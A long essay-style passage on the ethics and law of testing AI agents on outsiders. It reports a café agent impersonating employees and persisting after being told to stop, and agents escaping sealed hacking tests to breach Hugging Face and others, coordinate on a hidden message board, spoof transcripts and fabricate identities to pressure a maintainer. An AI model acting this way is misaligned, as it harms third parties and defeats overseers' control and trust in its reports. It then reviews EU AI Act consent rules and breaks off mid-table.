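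Suppliers and public officials had no say in the café experiment. Mona, the AI agent, applied to the Stockholm police for permission to put seats outside and included a sketch of a street it had never seen. The police sent the application back. Mona also sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to correct its own orders. Willison objects that it was unethical to take the time of people who had not opted into the experiment.

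Mona, the AI agent at Andon Labs's café, wrote to the alcohol licensing office in an employee's name because it expected officials to answer a human faster. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, it did this again under another employee's name after being told to stop. Andon Labs defends the café as a controlled environment for finding such failures before agents work without oversight. But the company controls only its side of the exchange, such as the café's payroll, and not the licensing office. Officials also can't discard an application as junk mail, so a public office is a particularly poor place to test an agent's honesty.

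An earlier trial by Andon Labs and Anthropic is easier to defend. In late 2025 they put an agent in charge of a vending machine in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, with a starting balance of $1,000 and a limit of $80 per order. The newspaper could presumably have refused to host the machine, and the suppliers were the only outsiders who had to deal with the agent.

In September 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier published two unsolicited emails in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The senders said they were AI agents and described their own experiments. One said it had a server, $4.75 and 24 hours to turn the money into $10. It was not allowed to use its operator's identity, forge documents or claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. The other said it had studied the sign-up forms of 257 online communities and found eight with traps for bots, such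 as a sum that only a machine would answer. It said it had not applied to join any of them. Schneier accepts that a person pretending to be an agent may have written the emails.

Both senders said they were AI, but neither email named the person behind the agent. The first complained that websites block agents that identify themselves just as they block those that hide. This gives agents, or the people who run them, a reason to hide, but a site that wants no agents has little reason to treat those that identify themselves any better. Agents can also ignore what a site wants. The blog AI Weirdness, whose author once received six emails from an agent within a minute, warns that they can add pages to wikis that forbid AI-written contributions.

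Kgomo's *When the Senders Are Machines* describes a sales pitch from an agent that disclosed it was an AI and promised to accept a refusal. Kgomo welcomes this but argues that a recipient also needs to know who authorised the contact and how to reach someone who can stop it. Another agent told the philosopher Toby Ord that a human reviewed its decisions about what to publish. Kgomo notes that this doesn't mean a human had approved the email to Ord.

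### Whether the emails were worth the cost

Sage gives its agents email accounts to test how well they can do real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event. They can't do much of either without contacting people. Binksmith also expected the December emails to waste very little time, which is probably right for Sage's own emails. If the 300 attempts reached 40 people and each spent three minutes reading, they lost two hours in total.

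However, Sage could have learned much of this without sending anything. Staff could have read the invented testimonials in drafts, and most of the emails never reached a real inbox. Sage did learn from Heifer's replies that an agent could turn a refusal into an endorsement, but a staff member could have played the charity and written a polite refusal. Only real recipients could show how angry a thank-you note would make them, though asking a few programmers beforehand would have given Sage a fair idea. Contact was more useful for the San Francisco event, because Sage could not have learned whether strangers would come to a park without inviting some.

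Holding messages back also makes a test less informative, because an unsent email gets no answer and the agent's next steps no longer resemble what it would do in the world. Sage's approval system is a sensible compromise on this point, since a person reads each message first and some real contact continues.

Some people are glad to hear from an agent. In *An AI Agent Emailed Me*, Danjou says one agent's cold email was better than most he receives from humans, and he continued the conversation. A ban on all unsolicited email from agents would have prevented that exchange. Still, Danjou's pleasure doesn't make such contact any more acceptable to Pike, and a tester can't easily tell beforehand whether a recipient will react like Danjou or like Pike.

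The stronger objection to imposing small burdens on strangers is that many testers impose them on the same people. Suppose 1,000 testers each let an agent email 20 strangers a week. Each person would receive about one email a year if the agents spread them evenly over a million people. But if the agents all chose from the same 1,000 well-known people, each of those people would receive 20 emails a week and lose an hour to them, at three minutes per email.

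The second case seems closer to what agents do. After writing to Pike, the agent in the AI Village listed the famous programmers Linus Torvalds, Brendan Eich and Ken Thompson as its next candidates. Schneier suspects that AI models learn from their training text that he is someone to write to about security problems. Agents have also contacted less famous people. The founder of DB Pro, which makes database software, heard from two after mentioning the product in a discussion with more than a thousand comments.

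Better agents may make this worse. Kgomo observes that people can easily dismiss an irrelevant pitch but have to think about a plausible criticism of their own work. An agent that met Sage's criterion could therefore take more of a recipient's time than one that sent obvious rubbish, and a hundred useful emails can still be too many. *How Agents Changed The Way I Manage Email* (Voorhees, 2026) describes "a tidal wave of AI-generated pitches" this year. Many were probably ordinary marketing, but they take up the same attention. A tester can't call the burden of its own emails minimal without knowing how many other agents are writing to the same person, and usually only that person knows.

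## AI agents that left their test environments, 2026

Sage and Andon Labs intended their agents to deal with outsiders. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had also reached outsiders, during tests that the companies had meant to seal. Testers don't ask outsiders to consent to a sealed test because containment should make consent unnecessary, so when containment fails, the test becomes a field test on people who have not consented.

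The tests measured how well AI models could break into computer systems. Developers want to know this before they release a model, so they give it practice targets and switch off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. Switching them off also makes an escape more dangerous.

### The breach at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports that a system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and reached internal data and credentials. The company detected the intrusion itself within days. Staff closed the security gaps, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, told law enforcement and advised users to check their accounts. The company did not know whose agents had done it.

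On July 21 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been testing two models on a set of security problems called ExploitGym, and the agents had escaped the test environment and searched for the answers. OpenAI's August technical report adds that between July 11 and July 13 the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

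OpenAI was slow to connect the intrusion at Hugging Face to its own agents. On July 17 it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert about OpenAI's network led staff to investigate, and on July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They told Hugging Face that day, nine days after the agents first got in.

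The agents also took over an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, used it as a base, and stored files in a stranger's account on another service. OpenAI also found that agents in other tests had entered a few more accounts without permission, using credentials that somebody had carelessly left exposed online.

Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the analysis because the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Staff used a freely available model instead. OpenAI had loosened such safeguards for the agents that carried out the attack.

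### Warnings that did not stop the test

OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They repaired the service, and tests resumed on July 7. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

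OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. This explains the decision to resume but only partly excuses it. Once a company knows that a sealed test leaks, continuing it amounts to a field test. OpenAI did not have to foresee that Hugging Face would be the victim to bear some responsibility, any more than Uber had to foresee who would be crossing the road in Tempe.

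### Anthropic's search

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives this timeline:

- **April:** the earliest of three incidents
- **July 23:** Anthropic begins its review and stops all cybersecurity tests
- **July 24:** it has identified all three incidents
- **July 27:** it sends notice to the three organisations affected
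- **July 30:** it publishes its account

The review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and the three incidents occurred in six of them. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the test environments.

In the first incident, a model attacked a company that happened to have the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded the email addresses of the company's users, read some of their chat histories and deleted an account. In the second, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, including one at a security company it had not targeted. In the third, a model lost its original target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application.

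The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything. Casar (2026), a US congressman who wrote to Anthropic about the incidents, points out that the earliest went undetected for roughly three months. Hugging Face had a better chance of noticing because it used AI-assisted monitoring and its intruders left more than 17,000 recorded events. A smaller organisation may never find out about a single intrusion that leaves fewer traces unless the tester tells it.

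The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports a fourth incident, which took place in January but which Anthropic did not discover until August. The first review had missed some transcripts, which staff found while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Anthropic, the agent had accidentally made its task impossible and tried repeatedly to give up, but the command to do so did not work. It then broke into a third party's system and read one person's personal information.

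The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident after deliberately giving its agents internet access, so containment had not failed. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs in late July. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure an open-source maintainer into accepting harmful code. The maintainer, who was not part of the test, prevented the harm by refusing. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of its first alert and has found no resulting damage.

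### What three incidents in 141,006 runs can tell us

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 2.1 per 100,000, or one in 47,000. If that rate held and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one incident in another 100,000 runs would be

1 − (1 − 3/141,006)^100,000 ≈ 88%

For 1,000 runs it would be only about 2%, so a small laboratory could run the same tests for years without trouble and conclude that its containment was sound.

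The 88% figure is rough. With only three incidents, a standard 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000, which puts the chance anywhere between 36% and more than 99%. The six runs were also not independent, since four hit the same company and all took place in environments from one supplier. If the supplier has fixed the fault, the rate may now be close to zero, but a similar fault could make many runs fail together. Casar also complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which models, kinds of test and period the 141,006 runs covered.

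The rate also depends heavily on what one counts.

| What is counted | Count | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in Anthropic's first review | 3 in 141,006 runs | 2.1 |
| Runs involved in those incidents | 6 in 141,006 runs | 4.3 |
| Incidents in Anthropic's wider search | 4 in about 481 million transcripts | 0.0008 |
| AISI runs in which agents acted against outsiders | 10 in 122 runs | 8,200 |

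The wider search included much work unrelated to hacking, while AISI combined a hard hacking task with an open connection. None of these rates reliably predicts the rate in a different test. But a company that runs hundreds of thousands of such tests can't treat a one-in-47,000 failure as unforeseeable. It should decide beforehand who will look for failures and who will contact the victims.

### How the companies explained it

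Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the effort to make models behave as people intend). It said that the models had wrongly treated real systems as part of the exercise, and that the newest model had stopped when it recognised a real company.

In September, Anthropic withdrew much of its earlier account. Researchers showed separate copies of one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, each piece of evidence from its run in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognized only about 1% as real in its written reasoning. The researchers also replayed the moment at which the newest model had stopped. It stopped again within ten steps in only 5.5% of replays, so the original outcome may have been lucky. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning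 and recklessness in the models.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident to training that had sometimes rewarded cheating, very persistent models and tasks that may have had no solution. The 898 problems included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on their message board. Most of the agents already had the correct answers but kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the scoring would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version did not check this, and the intrusion did not raise their scores.

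The explanation makes little difference to someone whose account an agent deleted, but it affects what the companies need to fix. If an open connection were the whole problem, closing it would be enough. A model that continues despite signs of harm also needs monitoring by a person or an automated system.

Both companies have changed their tests on both counts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence. Its cybersecurity tests now have no internet access by default, and a live monitor ends a run if the model tries to get out. OpenAI paused some of its training and extended its monitoring to more internal tests. After the most severe alerts, its staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, whereas on June 27 the test had continued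 by default.

### Should testers use live systems at all?

AISI gave its agents internet access because human attackers have it, and a test without it might understate what a model can do. Sealed tests can also miss bad behaviour. Anthropic had seen no sign of anything this severe in its checks before release. When it later re-created the Mythos 5 incident in simulation, newer models took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. But the newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, so the result is weak evidence of how they would act in a real one.

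However, the testers get the knowledge while strangers bear much of the risk, and some of that risk was unnecessary. AISI says it allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, but testers can often supply tools from an internal store instead. This doesn't guarantee containment, since OpenAI's agents got out through such a store. Even so, those agents had to find a way through it, and their attempts left signs that staff could have acted on. An open internet connection removes both the barrier and the warning.

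The argument for realism is good, but it mostly supports using realistic targets, and organisations can volunteer for that role, as they already do for mock attacks on their networks. A maintainer could likewise agree to receive suspicious contributions at some point during the year without knowing which ones. Even if less realistic, this would be a fairer way to test whether an agent can persuade someone to accept harmful code.

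### What outsiders are owed afterwards

Apology and repair cannot supply the missing consent, but a tester whose containment fails still has duties to the people affected, starting with looking for them. This falls to the tester because it holds the transcripts and, as Anthropic's case shows, victims may have noticed nothing. Transcripts alone may not be enough. METR investigated the OpenAI incident on site for six days, without payment, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see. A separate record of network traffic that the agent cannot alter would help settle whether the logs are reliable.

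Victims also need to be told quickly. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, while Anthropic identified its incidents on a Friday and gave notice on the Monday. A weekend's delay matters less when three months have already passed, but the weaknesses that let the agents in may still have been open. It would be better to warn people at the first credible sign. A false alarm might waste a few hours of their time, but that is usually less harmful than leaving stolen credentials in use. Individuals affected through an organisation should also be told, such as the users whose chats the agent read. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, to notify the users its agent had dealt with.

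Repair has been more uneven. Anthropic offered to help the organisations fix the damage, and OpenAI reported the flaws its agents had found and gave Hugging Face access to its models for defence. These steps are useful, but they do not repay the staff who worked around the clock. Nozick's second policy permits a risky act if the person responsible compensates those it harms, so under that policy OpenAI would also owe Hugging Face for that time. Financial compensation works less well for the person whose private messages an agent read.

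The last duty is to publish an account of the incident, including any corrections. In late July, Fortune (2026) compared a 23-page report from Hugging Face with seven bullet points from OpenAI, which published its full report a month later. Such accounts should also describe the extent of the investigation. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that finding no bulk extraction in the logs reviewed does not mean that no data was taken. On September 2, Casar asked Anthropic whether its three incidents were the only ones, and Anthropic disclosed the fourth a week later.

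Casar also wanted the logs, which outsiders need to check the company's claims. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript but initially held back the others to protect the victims, whom it did not name (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). That is a fair reason to withhold a victim's details from the public, but not from an independent investigator, and METR now has wide access. The victims were not consulted about the intrusion, but they can still have a say in whether anyone publishes their names.

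So far, much of what is publicly known about these incidents has depended on companies choosing to disclose it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Meta has disclosed a similar incident and that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI. A bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to report certain serious events. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the requirement would apply only to events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and every incident described here began inside a structured test.

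## What the law requires of real-world AI tests, 2024–2026

The AI Kill Switch Act would exempt structured tests from its reporting duty, but the European Union already regulates some of them. Article 60 of the EU's AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) sets conditions for testing AI systems among people outside a laboratory, and Article 61 lists what the tester must tell people before asking for their consent. Both articles have applied since August 2, 2026. They borrow heavily from medical research, but they would cover few of the agent tests described so far.

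### Which systems Article 60 covers

Article 60 applies only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists uses that make a system high-risk, such as sorting job applications, judging whether people can repay a loan and controlling borders. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* extended Article 60 to AI in certain regulated products, including medical devices and toys. For cars, aircraft and machinery, the new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow real-world tests. A state that allows them must adopt most of Article 60's conditions.

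Organising a street party and sending thank-you notes to programmers are not on any of these lists, so a company could test agents for these tasks in the EU without following Article 60. Hiring is a listed use. A company testing an agent like Luna, which interviewed applicants for Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, would need an approved plan and the applicants' consent if it ran the test in the EU.

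However, the 2026 regulation also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set the main duties for them. These rules now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from August 2, 2028 for products. Article 60 lets a developer test a system before it meets those duties. Until the duties apply, a company can apparently release a hiring agent without meeting them, so it has little reason to ask permission for a test.

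### What the tester must do

The tester first writes a plan that describes the purpose and methods of the test, where and when it will run, which people it will involve and how staff will monitor it. The tester submits the plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions*, the plan counts as approved if the authority does not answer within 30 days, unless national law rules this out. SPICE's stage gate had no deadline, and the project ended without a refusal. A deadline prevents that, but it also means a test can begin even if no official has read the plan, so the people exposed to it could fairly say that no public body had made a decision about it.

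Under Article 60, a test may last up to six months. The tester can extend it by another six by notifying the authority and explaining why, without waiting for a new approval. The AI Village, which has run since April 2025, would already have passed the limit if the article had covered it.

The tester must also make sure that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's "predictions, recommendations or decisions". This condition is harder to meet for agents than for software that ranks applicants. A manager can ignore a ranking, but an agent may already have phoned an applicant and offered work before anyone checks its decision. If authorities apply the condition strictly, an agent like Luna could recommend candidates, but a person would have to phone them.

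After a serious incident, the tester must report it and fix the problem at once, or else suspend or end the test. Inspectors may arrive unannounced. The tester is liable for damage under existing law but, unlike a company testing self-driving cars in California, does not have to show beforehand that it can pay.

Before people take part, the tester must tell them five things, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* sets out in full:

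- what the test is for and what inconvenience it may cause them
- the conditions of the test and how long they will take part
- their right to refuse, or to withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering for it
- how to ask for someone to reverse or disregard what the system decides
- the test's EU identification number and whom to contact

Participants also receive a dated copy of their consent. If they withdraw, they can have their personal data deleted, though withdrawal does not affect what the tester has already done. Consent must be for a particular test, so a general clause in a website's terms, like the one Facebook relied on in 2012, would not be enough.

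### Is the recipient of an email a "subject"?

The Act requires consent only from "subjects". Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, which reproduces the Act as amended to July 2026, defines a subject as "a natural person who participates in testing in real-world conditions". A natural person is a human being, so a company or an open-source project cannot be a subject, even if a test affects it. Article 60 gives the host of a test a right to refuse only if the host is itself using the system, in which case it must sign an agreement with the tester.

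The word "participates" is difficult to interpret because, in ordinary English, people who participate in something usually know they are doing so. If the Act used the word this way, only people who agreed to take part would be subjects, so the consent rule would protect only people who had already consented.

The rest of Article 60 counts against that reading. It allows police forces to test without consent when asking for it would make the test impossible, provided the test has no negative effect on "the subjects". These subjects do not know about the test, so a person can evidently be a subject without choosing to take part.

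But "subject" probably does not cover everyone whom a test affects. The Act uses a broader term, "affected persons", in describing whom it applies to, and the drafters could have used that term here. Article 61 also implies that the system may make a reversible decision about the subject. So "subject" seems most naturally to mean someone the system deals with or makes decisions about as part of the test.

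On this reading, an applicant whom a hiring agent interviews is clearly a subject. Someone who loses a job because the agent recommends another person is a subject only if they also applied. The hardest case is a former employer whom the agent emails for a reference. The agent takes up that person's time and relies on their answer, but makes no decision about them. They have "participated" about as much as the recipients of the party invitation, and the Act does not settle whether that is enough.

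To be safe, a tester could ask the applicant to warn the former employer and get the employer's agreement. That would be easy when the contact is a reference, but harder when an agent chooses its own contacts, because the tester could not know whom to ask until the agent had chosen.

### The research exemption

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of an AI system from the Act before its developer puts it on the market or into service, but this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A sealed test of a new hiring agent is therefore exempt, while a trial with real applicants is not.

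Losing the exemption does not by itself create a duty to obtain consent. A trial of the party agent among real neighbours falls within the Act, but Article 60 still does not apply because the agent is not high-risk. The main rule that might help the neighbours is a separate transparency rule, which requires developers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. This rule would have helped the Reddit users who debated the Zurich team's accounts, but it does not give people a right to refuse the test.

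A separate exemption, in Article 2(6), covers systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It does not exclude real-world testing, so a university that built an agent only to study how strangers respond to it might fall outside the Act, even if it ran the study in the field. This exemption is also easy to lose. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who publish their models or code on platforms such as GitHub may become liable under the Act.

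### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The escapes of summer 2026 are hard to classify under the exemption. The Act defines testing in real-world conditions as temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment, "with a view to" gathering data and checking that the system complies with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic had intended to keep their agents inside simulated environments, so on a literal reading they were not conducting real-world tests, even while their agents were inside other organisations' computers. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and legal experts were debating whether to update the law for this reason.

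The literal reading is perverse because a developer that openly plans a real-world test loses the exemption, while one that causes the same harm through poor containment keeps it. This is easier to accept for a first, unexpected escape than for a test that continues after staff know the system is escaping, as OpenAI's did in July. Parliament and the member states could close the gap by treating a test as real-world once the developer has good reason to think containment has failed.

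The European Commission may not need to win this argument, because Article 55 of the Act also requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, including risks from developing a model. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office made its first formal requests on August 24 and asked companies with the most capable models extra questions about Article 55.

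Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said in Dublin on October 14 that the office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had received the requests after the office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The requests cover, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

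Companies can argue that Article 55 does not cover an unreleased model, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face breach chiefly on an unreleased internal model. But Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that the agents also ran on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If that model was already on sale in Europe, the argument covers only part of the incident.

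Lawyers also disagree about what developers must report. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach and has signed the EU's code of practice, which sets a deadline of five days for reporting cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for reporting serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web observes that no deadline obviously applies when a model behaves in unintended ways but causes no measurable harm. The owner of a website that an agent has entered would probably still want to know.

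By early December, formal investigations looked likely. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that investigations could open that month or in January. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

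On the text alone, the companies seem to have the better argument about Article 60, and the Commission seems to have a reasonable one about Article 55. A finding against the companies would mean that they had managed a risk badly. The Act's consent rules protect only natural persons, so the finding would not establish that the companies had wronged Hugging Face by entering its servers without permission.

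### American research-ethics law

The United States has no general equivalent of Articles 60 and 61. Its main law on consent to research is the Common Rule, a set of regulations shared by many federal agencies. The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction with them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains or uses. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge.

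The words "about whom" allowed Princeton's ethics board to find no human subjects in a study that emailed people, because the researchers wanted information about websites. A board can reach the same finding for an agent test if the researchers say they are studying the agent.

| Person affected by a test | Do Articles 60 and 61 require consent? | Human subject under the Common Rule? |
|---|---|---|
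| Applicant whom a hiring agent interviews | Yes | Probably, because researchers record the applicant's answers |
| Former employer whom the agent emails for a reference | Unclear | Probably not, if researchers record only facts about the applicant |
| Stranger whom an agent invites to a street party | No, because the agent is not high-risk | Probably, if researchers study how people reply |
| Owner of the hall | No, for the same reason | Probably not, if researchers learn only about the hall |
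| Choir that wanted the hall that night | No | No |

The last column matters only if the Common Rule applies. The rule covers research that a participating federal agency conducts or funds. It normally doesn't cover a company that pays for its own test of an AI agent, as the editor of the journal that published Facebook's emotion study acknowledged. Private drug trials must still follow the Food and Drug Administration's own consent rules for the products it regulates. Even a company with federal funding could argue that improving its own product is not research under the Common Rule, because it does not seek generalisable knowledge.

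Linnet Taylor criticises this gap in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Medical research acquired institutional checks after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which US officials observed men with syphilis for four decades without treating them. Taylor argues that technology companies now experiment on people constantly without comparable checks. Taylor's examples include biometric and payment systems in refugee camps, and rent-free homes for families who serve as subjects of a marketing experiment. Because companies treat software as permanently unfinished, its ordinary users become test subjects, often without being able to see the experiment.

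Taylor is right that an experiment's size should not exempt it from review, but the essay is less convincing when it treats the whole spread of generative AI as one experiment. If every software release counted, an ethics committee would have to review almost everything a software company does, and it could hardly obtain consent from a whole society. Articles 60 and 61 provide the kind of check Taylor wants, but only for deliberate tests of listed systems. A useful American rule would probably have to be broader than the EU's, by including agents that contact strangers, but narrower than Taylor's definition of an experiment.

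### Whose permission counts on someone else's website?

An AI agent often acts for a user on a third party's site. The user has agreed to this, but the site's owner may have refused. American courts are considering such a dispute in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet whose agent can shop on Amazon for its user, and Amazon wants to keep the agent out.

A lower court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction that blocked Perplexity's AI shopping agent while the case continued. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled it. The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in breach of laws against computer hacking (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*), because the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction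 blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*).

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless". On September 10 the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The underlying lawsuit is still undecided. Rijo writes that no statute now lets retailers and publishers bar such agents, but a preliminary ruling about hacking laws doesn't support so broad a claim. A site may also be able to close a customer's account or block the agent technically.

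The court's reasoning is plausible when an agent buys the toothpaste its user asked for, just as people don't think a browser's maker enters every shop its customers visit. The reasoning is much less helpful to a company testing its own agent. An employee sets the goal, so the company is in effect the user and can't rely on anyone else's permission. The reasoning is also strained when an agent does something its user never asked for. If the operator of MJ Rathbun neither ordered nor knew about the agent's attack on Scott Shambaugh, it would be odd to say that the operator personally published it, though the operator may still be responsible.

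Even for ordinary shopping, the ruling answers a narrow question. A visit can be lawful even if the host has refused it, and as Shi and DiFranzo argue, the user's consent does not settle whether the visit is legitimate. The weight of the host's refusal seems to depend, as with San Francisco and r/changemyview, on how many people the host is deciding for. If Amazon excludes agents, it decides for a very large number of customers, some of whom may need help with shopping.

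### Asking a court to stop development

None of these laws gives the public a veto over AI tests. Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sought something close to a veto on November 12, 2026, when they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco and asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

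The groups have a reason to ask for a complete halt. If advanced AI could endanger everyone, a company could not protect people who object by letting them opt out. The leaders' warnings also make it hard for the companies to dismiss the danger as imaginary. But a warning that a product may be dangerous does not show that developing it is an unfair business practice. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law have also had to show that they lost money or property, which is difficult when the main harm they fear has not happened.

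In 1984, Jeremy Rifkin's foundation stopped the ice-minus test in court because the government had not supplied an environmental assessment, which it could still do. The nonprofits of 2026 want an order that better paperwork would not satisfy. The order would stop both sealed and field tests, and would make that decision for both those who want the models and those who fear them.

Unlike a group with a true veto, a court would at least have to hear the companies and give reasons. Its authority would also come from laws that Californians can change through their legislature. People in other countries share the risks and may want the benefits, but they have no such influence over the decision. The court also could not protect everyone who objects, because an order against five companies would leave other developers free to build the same kind of model elsewhere.

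## Stages, refusal and containment applied to AI agents

The law offers little help to a company that wants to test an AI agent fairly. Biologists and climate scientists have developed some useful methods, such as releasing something in increasingly large stages and asking for local permission. But they developed these methods for things that drift, fly or breed, and AI agents spread differently.

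### How agents differ from microbes, aerosols and mosquitoes

| | Can testers expose only willing people? | Can they recall the effects? | Does the affected group have a boundary? | Does a small test predict a large one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice-minus bacteria | Not if the bacteria drift | No, though stray cells may die out | Roughly, the farms and homes near the plot | For frost damage, but not for rare or regional effects |
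| Particles in the stratosphere | No | No, though small amounts disperse | Not once use is large enough to cool the climate | Poorly |
| Mosquitoes that die out | No | Mostly, by ending the releases | Often, as on an island | Fairly well |
| Gene-drive mosquitoes | No | Hardly, if the drive sustains itself | No | A small release may become a large one |
| AI agents | Often, if the agent can reach only listed people | They can stop the agent but not undo what people have read or lost | Yes for a website, no for scattered strangers | For errors in single contacts, but not for crowding |

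On the first point, the people an agent might affect are harder to identify in advance than those a mosquito might reach, even though an email, unlike a mosquito, goes to one address. *Aedes aegypti* rarely flies more than a few hundred metres, so a map shows roughly who lives within its range. An agent with an open internet connection has no such limit. Fortune (2026) reports that, between May and July, OpenAI's stray agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links to help each other with tasks. Nobody listing likely hosts would have included the teacher.

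An operator can switch an agent off in seconds, which nobody can do with bacteria in a field. But an agent's effects can last longer than the bacteria would. A false accusation or a leaked password stays online until somebody removes it. The links that one agent posted on the chemistry wiki were still available to other agents after it had stopped. This is slightly like a gene drive, though links do not copy themselves and one person can delete them.

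Online communities often have clearer boundaries than villages do, because a website has a record of its account holders. But one person may belong to fifty communities, and if each reasonably accepted one small test, that person would face fifty.

The fourth comparison depends on the kind of harm. If an agent invents a fact in one email out of 100, ten times as many emails will probably contain about ten times as many invented facts. Harm from crowding grows less predictably. One agent that offers $40 for a used desk hardly affects the price of desks, but ten thousand copies may bid for the same desks and make the same mistake on the same morning. Scientists similarly learn little about rainfall from a balloon-load of dust. People, unlike dust, also adapt, so a shopkeeper who answers the first agent politely may ignore the fiftieth. A company can also replace the model behind its agent overnight,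 and its test results are then for a different agent.

### A staged release for an agent that emails and trades

Suppose the company that tested the event agent now builds one that buys and sells used office furniture. The agent finds small firms, emails them, haggles and pays. In the release below, exposure grows only after good results, as in the World Health Organization's phases for mosquitoes. The numbers are illustrative.

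| Stage | Consent needed | Limits | Entry criterion | Stop rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
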